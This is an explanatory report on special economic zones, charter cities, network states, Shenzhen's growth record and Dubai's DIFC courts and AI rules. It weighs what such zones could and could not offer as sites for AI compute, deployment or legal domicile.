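# Charter cities, special economic zones and network states as places where advanced AI could concentrate

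## What special zones, charter cities and network states are

A special economic zone is a bounded area where a state applies different tax, customs or business rules from those in the rest of its territory. Governments have used such zones for decades to attract foreign factories. Some economists, founders and investors have extended the idea, first to charter cities and then to network states. A charter city is a new city with a founding charter that gives it much of its own law and administration within the territory of a sovereign host state. A network state is an online community that buys land in several places and seeks diplomatic recognition. Some of these places now try to attract AI companies, data centres, robots and AI agents. A small territory with its own rules and a great deal of AI might grow much faster than the country around it. Whether it could depends in part on which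 powers it actually holds and which stay with the host state.

### From customs relief to claimed sovereignty

UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2019*, a yearly survey from the United Nations trade and development body, counted about 5,400 special economic zones in 147 economies, up from roughly 4,000 five years earlier and 79 in 1975. UNCTAD's *New global alliance of special economic zones to boost development*, a 2022 announcement, gives a higher figure of more than 7,000 zones, with over 100 million workers, for the member associations of a new alliance. The figure is higher partly because the alliance also admits science parks, as UNCTAD's *The Sustainability Practices of Special Economic Zones* (2024) explains.

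These places differ in how much power the host gives up. In an ordinary zone, it gives up some revenue and some paperwork. According to UNCTAD, most zones offer tax incentives, relief from customs duties, and easier rules on land, permits, licences or hiring. A factory owner there is still subject to the national courts and police. "Free zone" is the Gulf name for a special economic zone, usually one that allows full foreign ownership and has its own licensing authority.

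Some zones also have their own commercial law. In 2004 the United Arab Emirates amended its constitution and passed a statute that lets each emirate host a "financial free zone". Federal civil and commercial law does not apply in these zones, which write their own, according to the courts of the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC). The statute, as published by ADGM, Abu Dhabi's counterpart to the DIFC, keeps the zones under all other federal laws and separately names the law against money laundering. The state also protected its domestic banking market. Firms licensed in the DIFC may not take deposits from that market or deal in dirhams, the national currency, according to the centre's regulator, the DFSA.

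Charter cities belong further up, at the level of general administration, courts and policing. They are defined by both their size and the scope of their powers. Fuller, in *Thinking About Special Zones at the City Scale*, describes a reform zone that starts with enough land to eventually hold a whole city. Mason and Lutter (2020), in *Introduction to Charter Cities*, want the host to delegate everything except criminal law, international treaties and the constitution, though they expect the first charter cities to get less. A year later, the Charter Cities Institute, the non-profit where Mason and Lutter worked, conceded in *State of Charter Cities 2021* that there were no charter cities yet, only what it called charter "towns".

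Three of those towns were in Honduras, under a 2013 law for Zones for Employment and Economic Development (ZEDEs, from the Spanish initials). The law went beyond the institute's ideal on policing. ZEDEs were to have their own police, autonomous courts and their own taxes, The Rio Times reported. Yet under Article 1 of the *Organic Law of Zones of Economic Development and Employment (ZEDE)*, they are an inalienable part of the Honduran state, and the national government keeps sovereignty, defence, foreign affairs, elections, identity cards and passports. It also keeps "application of justice", which seems to conflict with the law firm García & Bodán's reading of the same statute. Its *Organic Law of Areas of Employment and Economic Development in Honduras* describes independent courts with exclusive jurisdiction. Even a very generous grant of autonomy can therefore leave control of the courts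 unclear, and a zone and its host are likely to disagree about it.

Network states go furthest, because they claim sovereignty. In *The Network State*, the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan defines one as a "highly aligned online community" that can act together, pools its members' money to buy land in many countries, and eventually wins diplomatic recognition from existing states. His longer definition, which neither Facebook nor Bitcoin meets, adds a recognised founder, a cryptocurrency, a government by consent, and a blockchain census proving that the community has enough people, income and property to deserve recognition.

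This last step differs in kind from the others because no host state has given up any of its powers. Hillis points out in *Functional local & network sovereignties* that Srinivasan's scheme still depends on physical territory and on diplomatic recognition by existing states. Until a state grants that recognition, the community's land is ordinary private property under the law of the country it lies in, and the community has fewer legal powers than a customs zone, though it may claim far more.

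### Romer's proposal and the missing guarantor

The idea of the charter city began with the economist Paul Romer, who presented it in a 2009 TED talk. In *Technologies, Rules, and Progress* (2010), Romer divided useful ideas into technologies, which arrange physical objects, and rules, which structure dealings among people. Poor countries can copy technologies fairly easily, but rules are harder to copy because a national reform has to persuade or coerce everyone at once. People also tend to oppose a rule until they have lived under it. Most Stockholm residents opposed a charge for driving into the centre, but after a seven-month trial 52 percent voted to keep it.

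A new city on nearly empty land avoids this problem. Its founders write different rules, people who like those rules move in, and nobody else has to change. Romer's two models were Hong Kong and Shenzhen. Hong Kong ran on British rules, and many Chinese people moved there to live under them. In neighboring Shenzhen, China tried similar market rules under officials who answered to the Chinese government.

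In an interview with the Center for Global Development, a research organisation, the economist Paul Romer described three roles for countries in his charter city scheme. A host country provides land, a source country provides residents, and a guarantor country provides assurance that everyone will respect the charter. One country can fill more than one role. India could fill all three, with its central government protecting investors' property from seizure by local officials and protecting residents from investors who become monopolists. Brazil could be host and guarantor of a city for Haitians.

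In the version that made the idea famous, though, a well-governed country such as Canada or Denmark acts as guarantor and runs the city on another country's soil. A port or a power grid takes decades to pay back, and investors will not build one if the next government can scrap the rules. Some poor countries cannot credibly promise to keep the rules for that long, so they borrow the credibility of a state that can. Fuller's *Charter Cities Basics* argues that some nation or group of nations must ultimately back the charter, though perhaps only for a time, after which residents might vote on returning to the host's control.

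Critics called Romer's proposal colonialism. Romer replied that every party volunteers, because the host offers the land and only people who want to live under the charter move in. The officials would still answer to voters, but in the guarantor country, as with British rule in post-war Hong Kong. Residents would live much as green-card holders do in the United States. This is a good reply, but it covers only people who choose to enter. Devpolicy Blog's *Why charter cities have failed* (2019) discusses the land just outside the city, where new problems would fall on a host that may lack the means to deal with them and on a distant guarantor.

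Neither of Romer's attempts produced a city. In Madagascar, people rioted over a plan to lease a Connecticut-sized tract to the South Korean company Daewoo for 99 years, and the president, who had been talking to Romer, resigned. In Honduras, Romer withdrew from the project in 2012.

Later projects dropped the outside guarantor. Mason and Lutter reject it as "neither desirable nor politically feasible". In their model, a private developer signs a partnership with the host country, which keeps sovereignty over the city. Romer's later view is less clear. In *Local Governments Are Changing the World*, a 2018 essay for Cato Unbound, Lutter wrote that Romer had seemingly widened the definition so that it no longer required a guarantor. A year later, Devpolicy Blog described Romer as moving the other way, towards rich countries acquiring land in poor ones outright.

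Dropping the guarantor removed a political obstacle, since governments no longer had to invite in a foreign administration, but it also removed the answer to the credibility problem. The economist Lant Pritchett, replying to Lutter in the same Cato Unbound exchange, argued that a state with good institutions has no use for a charter city, and that a state with bad ones will plunder or undermine it. The guarantor was meant to deal with the second case. Developers have instead turned to legal instruments such as stability guarantees, in which a host promises not to change a zone's rules for a fixed number of years, and investor-state arbitration, in which a foreign investor sues a state before a private tribunal under a treaty. These may win an investor money after a host breaks its word, but they do not put an outside government in charge of the city. Próspera, the best known of the ZEDEs,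 warns anyone relying on its legal stability that its countermeasures are not guaranteed to preserve it.

### What a zone can do for AI

An AI-rich enclave is a small territory where people build, use or legally register AI far more intensively than in the country around it. A zone can become one as a compute site, which houses the chips; as a deployment site, which allows AI and robots to work in its streets, ports, clinics or offices; or as a legal domicile, where AI ventures, or perhaps one day AI agents themselves, can register. Legal domicile may include legal personality, the capacity to own property, make contracts and be sued, which companies have even though they are not people.

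| Role | What a zone can offer | What it cannot supply alone |
|---|---|---|
| Compute site | Land, a power supply, fast building permits, relief from tax and import duty | Advanced chips; military protection for the buildings that hold them |
| Deployment site | Waived or lighter rules for robots, vehicles and AI services; space for trials; visas for engineers, if the host delegates them | Advanced hardware; defence; permission to sell the results in other markets |
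| Legal domicile | Quick registration, low tax, its own company law, sometimes its own courts and new kinds of legal status | Bank accounts and payment links abroad; recognition of its companies and judgments by foreign courts |

A zone can have one of these three roles without the others. A data center may use local electricity without benefiting the people nearby, because its customers can be anywhere, and a company registry doesn't need a data center. News that a zone has attracted "AI" is therefore not very informative unless it specifies which role the zone has.

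Supplying compute is the role that governments currently advertise most. *Why Gujarat Wants To Become India's AI Capital* (Vatsa, 2026) puts the Dholera special investment region at the centre of the western Indian state's plan. Land and permits are the easiest things for such plans to secure. Power is less certain, and UNCTAD lists unreliable electricity among the usual reasons why zones fail, along with sites too far from infrastructure and skilled workers. Chips are harder still to secure, because a handful of foreign companies design and make the best ones and their governments can restrict sales. For example, Innovation City, in the United Arab Emirates, opened a data centre in July 2026 that runs on B200 processors from Nvidia, an American company. *Innovation City Launches UAE's First Sovereign AI Data Centre* (CairoScene, 2026) describes it as the country's first "sovereign" AI data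 centre.

Even the Honduran law leaves defence to the host government, and a zone of a few thousand people could hardly provide its own. Recognition abroad is a different sort of limit, because neither the zone nor its host can grant it. A zone can register a company quickly, but a bank in London decides whether to open an account for that company, and a court in New York decides whether the zone's judgments count. Zones also depend on their host's financial system. In 2021 the Charter Cities Institute, which favours these projects, wrote that international payments made it very difficult to do business in Honduras, and that an entrepreneur was founding a bank in Próspera to get round the problem.

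Until recently, a small population would have limited what any of these places could produce. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by using software tools, reduce that limit. By late 2026 they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, they work alone or in large teams, and they write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. People still direct and check them, and methods for monitoring them are imperfect. But a zone with a few hundred residents and enough computing power, some of it perhaps rented from abroad, could now produce software, designs or research that once needed a very large staff. Physical goods still need machines, materials and a port. UNCTAD warned in 2019 that new technology could make cheap labour, the traditional advantage of most zones, less important. If that happens, zones will be left to compete on their rules,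 electricity and legal status.

Every such place raises the questions of who can shut it down and who outside it benefits. The host's legislature may repeal the law behind the zone, and its courts may strike that law down. A chip supplier, a power company or a foreign bank may be able to stop the work even if the law stays in place. As for outside benefits, the Charter Cities Institute hopes charter cities will spur national reform, while UNCTAD found that too many existing zones are enclaves with little effect on the economy around them. A garment zone at least provides wages to people who live nearby. A zone where software does most of the work would have to share its gains in other ways, such as taxes, rent, purchases from local suppliers, cheaper services or rules that the rest of the country copies. Most of these depend on terms that the host negotiates before the zone grows rich.

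## Shenzhen and the measured record of special economic zones

Shenzhen lies on China's southern coast, across a narrow river from Hong Kong. China opened a special economic zone there in August 1980, and over the next 28 years the city's economy grew by an average of 26.9 percent a year. Paul Romer used Shenzhen as one of his two models for the charter city. The growth is well documented, but it is much less clear how much of it the zone's rules caused, or whether zones elsewhere have had similar effects.

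### The rules of 1980

In the 1970s China had a planned economy, in which the state set prices and assigned people to jobs. Deng Xiaoping's government wanted to try market methods without risking the whole country, so it picked four coastal sites far from Beijing. Yuan, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2010) explain in the World Bank book *Building Engines for Growth and Competitiveness in China* why Shenzhen was especially easy to reform. The area had almost no state-owned industry, so few people stood to lose from new rules, and residents could see how much better their neighbours in Hong Kong lived.

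The National People's Congress' *Regulations on Special Economic Zones in Guangdong Province* (1980) had only 26 articles. They let foreigners and overseas Chinese open factories in parts of Shenzhen, Zhuhai and Shantou, alone or with a Chinese partner. Investors paid 15 percent income tax, imported machinery and materials free of duty, and could send their profits abroad. They hired workers on contracts and could dismiss them under those contracts. The state kept ownership of the land, and Chinese law still applied except where the regulations provided otherwise. Factories had to export their goods unless a provincial committee let them sell inside China, in which case they paid customs duty.

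Government, not investors, ran Shenzhen, and at first that same provincial committee managed the zone directly instead of the city. It approved investments, allotted land and kept order. Beijing kept control of railways, post and telecommunications, banking, civil aviation and defence, and delegated other management to Guangdong province. Shenzhen's own government could approve assembly projects that needed less than $1 million of imported equipment, while larger ones went to the province. In November 1981 the province passed rules on labour, entry and exit, and company registration for all its zones, plus rules on land and administration for Shenzhen alone. All of them had to wait for Beijing's approval, according to *Current Hong Kong-China Economic Developments* (1981), a set of confidential monthly notes.

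Shenzhen received lawmaking power only in 1992, and had to use it within the limits of the constitution, the basic national laws and administrative regulations. By mid-2007 the city had adopted 296 regulations and decisions. Yuan and colleagues report that about a third followed models from Hong Kong or foreign countries, and another third adjusted existing Chinese law to local needs. Shenzhen had much less formal autonomy than Honduras later gave its ZEDEs, but it could do a lot with that autonomy because higher officials wanted the experiment to work.

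### How the rest of China copied it

Some of Shenzhen's reforms spread quickly. In 1984 it began tying part of each worker's wage to results, and by the middle of 1985 other parts of the country were doing the same. Other reforms took longer to spread. Shenzhen abolished food ration vouchers in 1984, ten years before the rest of China. It let in a foreign bank in 1982, auctioned rights to use state land later in the decade, and opened a stock exchange in 1990. In 2001 it extended pensions to workers on labour contracts, a measure that Yuan and colleagues describe as the basis of the later national system.

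Beijing also copied the zone itself. It set up 14 smaller industrial zones in coastal cities between 1984 and 1988, made the whole province of Hainan a special economic zone in 1988, and added another 35 industrial zones in 1992. Provinces and towns set up their own, and by 2004 China had nearly 7,000 industrial parks. The central government then closed or merged most of them, leaving 1,568 by the end of 2006. The original zones had lost much of what made them unusual by 1992, because the government had by then opened the entire coast and every inland provincial capital to foreign business.

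This is probably the best argument for zones as a tool of national reform, but it comes mostly from people close to the project. Yuan teaches at Shenzhen University, and the chapter credits the city with very many firsts. *Bottom Up Institutional Change and Growth in China* traces 25 sets of reforms from county to county over the three decades after 1976, and finds that new practices often appeared before the central government had approved them. Some of what looks like copying from Shenzhen may therefore have started in several places at once. Copying also depended on the host having set up the zone in order to learn from it, which not every host does.

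### Why millions of workers came

Shenzhen, usually described as a former fishing village, had about 30,000 people in the 1970s according to UN-Habitat, the United Nations agency for cities, and 314,100 in 1979 according to the city's statistical yearbook. The smaller figure probably covers only the border town, and the larger one the county around it. Du (2019) recounts in *Demystifying Shenzhen* that the 1982 master plan allowed for about a million people. The city passed a million in 1987 and had 17.6 million by 2020. Du argues that central policy and planning should not get all the credit for this growth.

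People moved to Shenzhen because there was work and employers were free to hire them. The city's early factories mostly processed and assembled goods for export, which required many workers but little schooling. Elsewhere the state still allocated many jobs, and the inland provinces had too few jobs. The city's labour statistics show about 95,000 migrant workers from towns and villages in 1979 and 2.1 million in 1999, when they made up half of the city's workers. Even in 2020, only a third of residents held local household registration, which ties Chinese citizens to a home district.

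Population growth accounts for roughly half of Shenzhen's boom. Between 1980 and 2008, the economy grew by 26.9 percent a year to nearly 800 times its original size, which is between nine and ten doublings. The population grew 29-fold over the same period, from 333,000 to 9.5 million, which accounts for nearly five of those doublings. Higher output per person accounts for the rest. This split is only arithmetic, since the newcomers were also a reason to build the factories and ports that made each worker more productive.

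A zone with enough AI and robots could double its economy several times without millions of newcomers. It might also double faster, since factories can turn out robots more quickly than a city can house migrants. But it would not provide the jobs that were the main way poor inland districts shared in Shenzhen's growth.

### The rules or the location

Shenzhen had three sister zones. Zhuhai and Shantou opened under the same 1980 regulations, and Xiamen, in neighbouring Fujian, followed that October with similar privileges. *Building Engines for Growth and Competitiveness in China* gives their growth rates for the first few years, and the doubling times below follow from those rates.

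| Place | Growth per year, 1980–84 | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 58% | 1.5 years |
| Zhuhai | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Xiamen | 13% | 5.7 years |
| Shantou | 9% | 8.0 years |
| China as a whole | about 10% | 7.3 years |

Shantou had much the same law as Shenzhen, but it grew more slowly than China as a whole and did not catch up later. *The Research on the Stagnant Development of Shantou Special Economic Zone* (2017) describes two decades of stagnation there and examines the government's decision to split the original Shantou district as a possible partial cause.

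Shenzhen bordered Hong Kong, which had capital, managers and a world port, and in 1981 it took in half of all the foreign direct investment in China (money that foreigners put into businesses they own or control, as opposed to loans or traded shares). The comparison is imperfect because Shenzhen's zone was the largest of the four and had some rules that the others didn't. Still, given the figures in the table, it is hard to attribute Shenzhen's results to regulations alone.

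Governments tend to put zones in promising places, so a place that does well with a zone might have done well without one. Wang (2013), in *The economic impact of Special Economic Zones*, dealt with part of this problem by using the order in which Chinese cities received their zones. If one city got a zone in 1988 and another in 1992, for example, the second city's record between those years gives some idea of what would have happened to the first without a zone. Wang compared changes over time rather than levels, so a permanent advantage such as a good harbour drops out of the calculation.

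*Do Place-Based Policies Work?* (Wang 2019), a summary for policymakers, estimates that a city's own zones raised its foreign investment per person by 112 percent and its productivity growth by 1.6 percentage points. Domestic investment did not fall, and wages rose by more than the cost of living. Some of the measured gain may have come from other advantages, however. The cities that got zones early also had better roads, ports and telephone networks, and the estimates do not remove the effect of a harbour becoming more valuable as the country opened to trade. *Essays on incentives and Chinese economic reform* (Wang 2010), a doctoral thesis, used the same kind of comparison and found 58 percent more foreign investment and 0.6 points of productivity growth. Both versions show a real gain, but its exact size is uncertain.

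Lu, Wang and Zhu (2019), in *Place-Based Policies, Creation, and Agglomeration Economies*, worked on a much smaller scale. They used firm records with map coordinates to compare villages inside and outside the zones that China set up between 2005 and 2008, which were about 42 percent of all its zones. An earlier draft, *Do Place-Based Policies Work?* (2015), paired areas on either side of a zone's boundary. These areas usually share the same port, roads and supply of workers, so the main difference between them is the zone.

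After two years the zone areas had 58 percent more capital, 49 percent more output and 35 percent more employment than the areas outside. Most of the gain came from new firms. Lu and colleagues calculated a net benefit of $15.62 billion over three years by adding up profits, wages and rents and subtracting the tax that the government gave up. Industries that rely on machinery gained more than those that rely on labour, which matters for automated zones because it suggests that a zone's advantages do not depend on cheap workers.

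Workers gained less, as wages in these zones rose by only 2.9 percent in two years. Wang, comparing whole cities, likewise found that later zones raised wages less than the early ones did.

### Activity taken from next door

Critics have long suspected that zones mostly move business rather than create it, which would also distort measurements of their effects. If a zone draws ten factories from the neighbouring district and creates none, the zone gains ten and the district loses ten. A study that compares these changes would find a difference of twenty, even though the country has gained no factories.

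Wang tried to measure this directly and found that zones in neighbouring cities reduced a city's foreign investment per person by about 33 percent, a serious loss for a city without its own zone. A city's own zones raised it by 112 percent, so Wang concludes that most of the investment was new to the country. Lu and colleagues found no significant harm to firms just outside the zones. Wang concedes, though, in summarising their work, that an investor who picks a zone over a distant city appears in the data as a new firm, even though the firm would have opened elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues report that some Chinese owners set up fake joint ventures with foreigners because foreign-backed companies paid lower tax.

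Spillovers can also make an estimate too low. *Three's a crowd* (2026) studies a zone in Campania, in southern Italy, which covers 37 of the region's 550 municipalities and gives tax incentives only to certain industries. A natural method is to compare the favoured industries with the others, inside and outside the zone, before and after it opened. But a local builder or haulier may get work from a new factory without being in a favoured industry. A study that counts that business as unaffected will underestimate the zone's effect. No comparison group removes both problems completely, because a neighbour close enough to resemble the zone is also close enough to be affected by it.

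Not every study of China finds a benefit. Burge and Wu (2017) looked at whole provinces and asked whether free trade zones, industrial zones and spending on investment promotion led to more jobs in foreign-funded firms. The provinces that promoted investment hardest had the most investment, but the study found only limited evidence that the promotion was the cause. A real local effect might not show up in province-wide data, because provinces are so large. Zheng (2024), in *How Does the National New Area Impact the Local Economy?*, estimated how the island city of Zhoushan would have grown if Beijing had not made it a "new area", a later designation similar to the special economic zone. For four years the policy made the local economy more efficient but slowed its growth, then both effects faded.

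Later zones generally seem to bring smaller benefits. Wang found this in China, where later zones also caused more diversion than early ones. A firm that can choose among hundreds of similar zones gains little from one more, and it will move for a small tax advantage. The same could happen to places that attract AI firms with light rules or fast permits, since other governments can offer those too.

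### Zones outside China

China is a poor guide to how zones perform elsewhere, and Shenzhen is a worse one. Most writing on the roughly 5,400 zones in UNCTAD's 2019 count consists of case studies, usually of successes. Frick, Rodríguez-Pose and Wong (2019) tried to correct for this in *Toward economically dynamic special economic zones in emerging countries*, which uses a sample of 346 zones in 22 countries.

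Few zones publish reliable figures on output, so Frick and colleagues used satellite images taken at night. The images rate the brightness of each area of roughly one square kilometre from 0 to 63. The researchers drew a circle around each zone, added up the light inside it, and tracked the total from 2007 to 2012. They adjusted for nearby highways, coastlines and dense housing, which distort the readings. Among the zones for which they could find employment figures, brighter zones had more workers.

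The median zone grew by only 2.8 percent over the whole five years. The average was much higher, at 14.7 percent, because a few zones grew very fast. Of the 346 zones, 163 grew by more than 5 percent, 150 stayed about the same and 33 shrank. Only 65 clearly outpaced their national economies, about a quarter fell well behind, and the average zone grew at roughly the national rate.

These figures show how zones performed but don't isolate the effect of zone status. A zone in a depressed region might keep pace with its country only because it is a zone, and the brightness totals would not show this. Light is also a crude measure. A factory that switches from sewing shirts to designing chips may produce far more value without getting any brighter, as may a building full of AI servers. Even so, the results count against expecting a zone to boom because Shenzhen did.

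Frick and colleagues also found that larger zones grew faster, as did zones near big cities, near large foreign markets and in countries that already had some industry. Tax breaks and other incentives had no consistent link with growth. Growth was generally hard to sustain as zones aged, and governments often struggled to use zones to move into more advanced industries. In a draft paper, however, Lu and colleagues found that access to markets and transport made little difference to how well Chinese zones worked, perhaps because those zones were already close enough to both.

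Supporters of charter cities can fairly reply that most zones offer a tax holiday and a customs office, and that if tax holidays do little, the poor average is weak evidence about zones with deeper reforms. The largest zone in the sample also covered only 998 hectares, while Shenzhen's original zone covered 32,750, about 33 times as much. The sample therefore cannot show how a city-sized zone with its own commercial rules would perform.

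However, the lack of a direct test doesn't show that deep reform works. The original Chinese zones came closest to testing it, and their early growth ranged from spectacular to below average. Their reform was also unusual, since it brought markets into an economy that had largely banned them. Wang thinks China's zones did so well partly because the institutions around them were so poor, and expects zones in rich countries with good institutions to relocate more activity than they create. By that logic, an AI zone would gain most where national rules block something AI firms badly want to do, and very little where the rest of the country already allows it.

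### Shenzhen after cheap labour

Shenzhen's economy no longer depends on assembly work. From 1995 its government promoted technology companies, and the output of its high-tech industries rose from $0.34 billion in 1991 to $111 billion in 2007. The city's economy produced about $557 billion in 2025. This history is relevant to governments that want to start with AI, because Shenzhen had 15 years of export manufacturing, with the suppliers, engineers and port that came with it, before it made technology the goal.

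Shenzhen's manufacturers are now replacing some of their labour with machines. The China Development Institute's *The Most Innovative City in China* describes many local companies building fully automated factories faster, especially after the pandemic left them short of workers. In this report's terms, that makes Shenzhen a deployment site, with customers and spare parts already nearby. Its 1992 lawmaking power also lets the city write its own rules for robots and AI services, and adjust existing laws that fit them badly. The city must still stay within the constitution and the basic national laws, so a conflicting rule would need Beijing's consent.

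## Dubai's free zones and their separate courts

Dubai, one of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), received permission to opt out of some of the country's laws, whereas Shenzhen received permission to adjust China's. Firms in the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a free zone of office towers near the middle of the city, make contracts under the centre's own commercial law and take disputes to its English-language courts. The Dubai police still handle fraud committed there.

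### From a port to a financial district

Dubai opened its first free zone in 1985 beside a deep-water port at Jebel Ali, about 35 kilometres down the coast from the old town. At the time, federal company law required Emiratis to own at least 51 percent of almost every company. In the free zone, foreigners could own all of a company, import goods duty-free and take the profits home.

The government repeated this formula in one industry after another. Dubai Internet City opened in 2000 with ready-built offices for technology firms, and Microsoft and Oracle put regional headquarters there. Zones for media, health care and education followed. Companies linked to the government or the ruler usually built the offices and collected the rent. Much of the newer city developed as a string of these districts.

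In 2021 the UAE let foreigners own most kinds of company outright anywhere in the country, as its free zones already did. As in China, the zones lost much of their original advantage once the rest of the country copied them. The DIFC, founded in 2004, still offered a separate legal system.

By mid-2026 the centre had 10,018 active companies, including 1,134 regulated financial firms, according to Dubai Media Office's *DIFC records industry-leading achievements in H1 2026* (2026). Its workforce was 50,200 in December 2025, according to Semafor's *Dubai business hub tops 10,000 companies* (2026), and the number of registered companies has kept growing despite the Iran war. That workforce is a little over 1 percent of Dubai's population of roughly four million. The centre's 2025 revenue was AED 2.13 billion, or about $580 million, according to DIFC's *Dubai International Financial Centre announces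 landmark annual results for 2025* (2026). These figures don't show the centre's share of Dubai's economy, because its revenue excludes what its tenants produce and a registered company may produce nothing.

### How the DIFC got its own law

Dubai could not write its own commercial law, because the constitution reserved banking, company law, labour relations and the main civil and criminal laws for the federation. The UAE's *Constitutional Amendment No (1) of 2003* (2004) rewrote Article 121 to give the federation the power to decide how financial free zones would be set up and how far they would be exempt from federal rules. Dubai's autonomy is therefore granted by the federation, which could in principle narrow it.

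The UAE's *Federal Law No. (8) of 2004 on Financial Free Zones* followed two months later. Under it, a federal decree creates each zone, and the federal cabinet fixes its location and size. The exemption from federal civil and commercial law covers most of a business's dealings with other businesses and its staff, such as contracts, company structure, insolvency and employment. It does not cover crime, immigration or federal taxes.

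The law also limits competition between zone firms and firms outside. Besides banning dirham business, it restricts zone firms' insurance work within the UAE to reinsurance (insuring other insurers). Zone firms must keep their physical presence inside the zone's boundary. Federal officials may inspect the zone and report to the cabinet.

Federal commercial law does not apply in the centre. The ruler of Dubai issues its laws instead, and its president and other bodies issue the regulations beneath them. Dubai's law on the centre gives it financial and administrative independence but attaches it to the government, and the ruler appoints its president. The current president, Sheikh Maktoum bin Mohammed, is the ruler's son and also serves as Dubai's First Deputy Ruler and the UAE's finance minister.

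The centre's courts follow the common law, the English tradition in which judges' past decisions bind later cases, while the rest of Dubai relies mainly on written codes and Arabic-language courts. Under Dubai's 2025 law on the DIFC Courts, only these courts hear civil, commercial and employment cases involving the centre's firms. Others can opt in by written agreement. In the first half of 2026 the DIFC Courts received 810 cases worth $2.73 billion, including 243 in which the parties had opted in. Some of those disputes had no party based in the UAE, according to Dubai Media Office's *DIFC Courts attract parties from UAE, 22 jurisdictions in H1 2026* (2026).

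These courts depend on the state around them. They pass suspected crimes to Dubai's attorney general and cannot jail anyone, even for contempt of court, according to the law firm KBH's *Summary of DIFC Courts. Law No. (2) of 2025*. To seize property elsewhere in Dubai, the winner of a case needs an Arabic translation of the judgment and the help of the ordinary courts, which may not reconsider the merits. The ruler appoints the judges and can remove one only for incapacity or misconduct, after an inquiry by a committee that the ruler sets up.

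An AI company in the DIFC can write its contracts under familiar, predictable law. But if its chatbot publishes something that federal criminal law forbids, the DIFC's courts have no power to protect the company.

### Regulation 10 on autonomous systems

The DIFC has used its lawmaking power to regulate AI, but only where AI handles personal data. Its Regulation 10 (2023) covers any machine-based system that works with some autonomy, processes personal data and produces output from it. The definition includes systems that set their own purposes, so it applies to AI agents as well as simpler software.

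The regulation always places responsibility on a person or a company, not on the AI. Suppose a wealth manager uses an AI system to vet new clients, and a software company runs the system for it. Even if it never operates the system itself, the wealth manager is the "deployer" and has the duties of a data controller, the party legally responsible for how personal data is used. The software company is the "operator" and has the lesser duties of a data processor.

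The regulation's main requirements, in the order of its clauses, are as follows:

- **Training data.** Anyone who uses personal data to train or run the system must follow the centre's ordinary data-protection principles.
- **Notice.** On first use, clients must learn what purposes people have set for the system, whether it can set more, within what limits, and what happens to its output. The notice must also describe the safeguards and any standards behind the design.
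- **Human intervention.** On request, the firm must show that the system calls in a person when its output might be discriminatory, when the police or another authority needs the data, or when it might break the rules on digital communications.
- **Register.** The firm must keep a list of what it uses the system for and who receives the data. It can withhold trade secrets from clients when it hands over evidence, but not from the Commissioner, who is the centre's data-protection regulator.
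- **Design.** Systems must be ethical, fair, transparent, secure and accountable.
- **Purposes.** A system may pursue only purposes that people have set or approved, or that it has derived from human principles within human limits.
- **High-risk uses.** These are, roughly, uses of new technology that materially increase the risk to people's rights. Here the system may not set any purposes itself. The firm must appoint an Autonomous Systems Officer, and the system must meet certification requirements that the Commissioner has already established.
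- **Complaints.** People can challenge a system's decisions about them.

The conditions in the high-risk clause all apply together, so nobody may put a system to a high-risk use until the Commissioner has set the certification requirements. More than two years after the regulation took effect, Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026) still described those requirements as expected later in the year. The law firm's summary joins the conditions with "or", which would make any one of them enough, but the regulation uses "and". Read literally, the regulation had banned high-risk AI in a zone that was advertising to attract AI companies, though firms probably did not treat it as a ban.

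Mayer Brown mentions no fines or enforcement cases. Firms do face some pressure, though, because people can now sue over breaches of the data-protection law under the "private right of action" that Bird & Bird's *DIFC enacts amendments to Data Protection Law* describes. In 2026 the centre also proposed to amend Regulation 10. Hadef & Partners' *AI and Data Privacy* (2026) reports that the changes would add safety to the list of design principles, cover AI in physical devices, and let the Commissioner accept certificates from outside schemes. Accepting outside certificates might finally make certification workable, because the centre would not have to build a whole scheme of its own.

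The DIFC's written rules are fairly strict compared with those of other places that don't host a leading AI developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22 percent of the provisions studied were binding law, and that outside the European Union none of the twenty jurisdictions required a model's developer to evaluate it. Regulation 10 is binding, but it too mostly regulates the businesses that use a system rather than the company that trained the underlying model. It doesn't cover an AI that handles no personal data, such as one that trades oil futures or searches for software vulnerabilities.

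### Licences, laboratories and addresses

In May 2024 the centre opened the Dubai AI Campus, a 10,000-square-foot space with more than 75 registered businesses, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *H.H. Sheikh Hamdan Inaugurates Dubai AI Campus Cluster At DIFC Innovation Hub*. That is about 130 square feet per business. The campus was also to offer some computing power on Nvidia's DGX machines, which are ready-built AI computers, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed inaugurates Dubai AI Campus Cluster*. These can help a start-up test a model, but they cannot replace the very large data centres that the Emirates are building in Abu Dhabi.

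The centre launched a dedicated AI licence later that year, according to Dubai Eye 103.8's *DIFC rolls out first-of-its-kind AI Licence*. The Dubai AI Campus says its AI and Web3 licences support activities including AI research, AI consultancy, IT infrastructure and public networking services. A licence permits a company to do certain kinds of business, but it is not evidence that the company trains or runs a model in Dubai.

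The official statistics do not separate these companies either. They put 1,933 firms in the category "AI, FinTech and innovation", which could include a laboratory, a payments app and a consultancy. The whole centre had 8,844 companies at the end of 2025, with an average of fewer than six workers each, though a bank may employ hundreds of people and a holding company none. The campus also planned for small firms. Its targets for 2028, according to Dubai Eye 103.8, were more than 500 companies and 3,000 jobs.

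The centre's governor, Essa Kazim, said in a speech covered in Al Bayan's *«دبي المالي العالمي» يستقطب 2200 شركة جديدة خلال 9 أشهر بنمو 26%* (2026) that the new arrivals create jobs, make Dubai their base and carry out global transactions from there. That is surely true of some of them. A five-person company can also do a great deal with AI agents and rented computing power, so a small office does not prove that a firm is only a registered address. For outsiders to tell which kind of firm is common, the centre would have to publish how many licensed firms have staff who build or direct AI in Dubai, and how much those firms earn from that work. Semafor similarly points out that the register as a whole does not show the scale of each company's operations.

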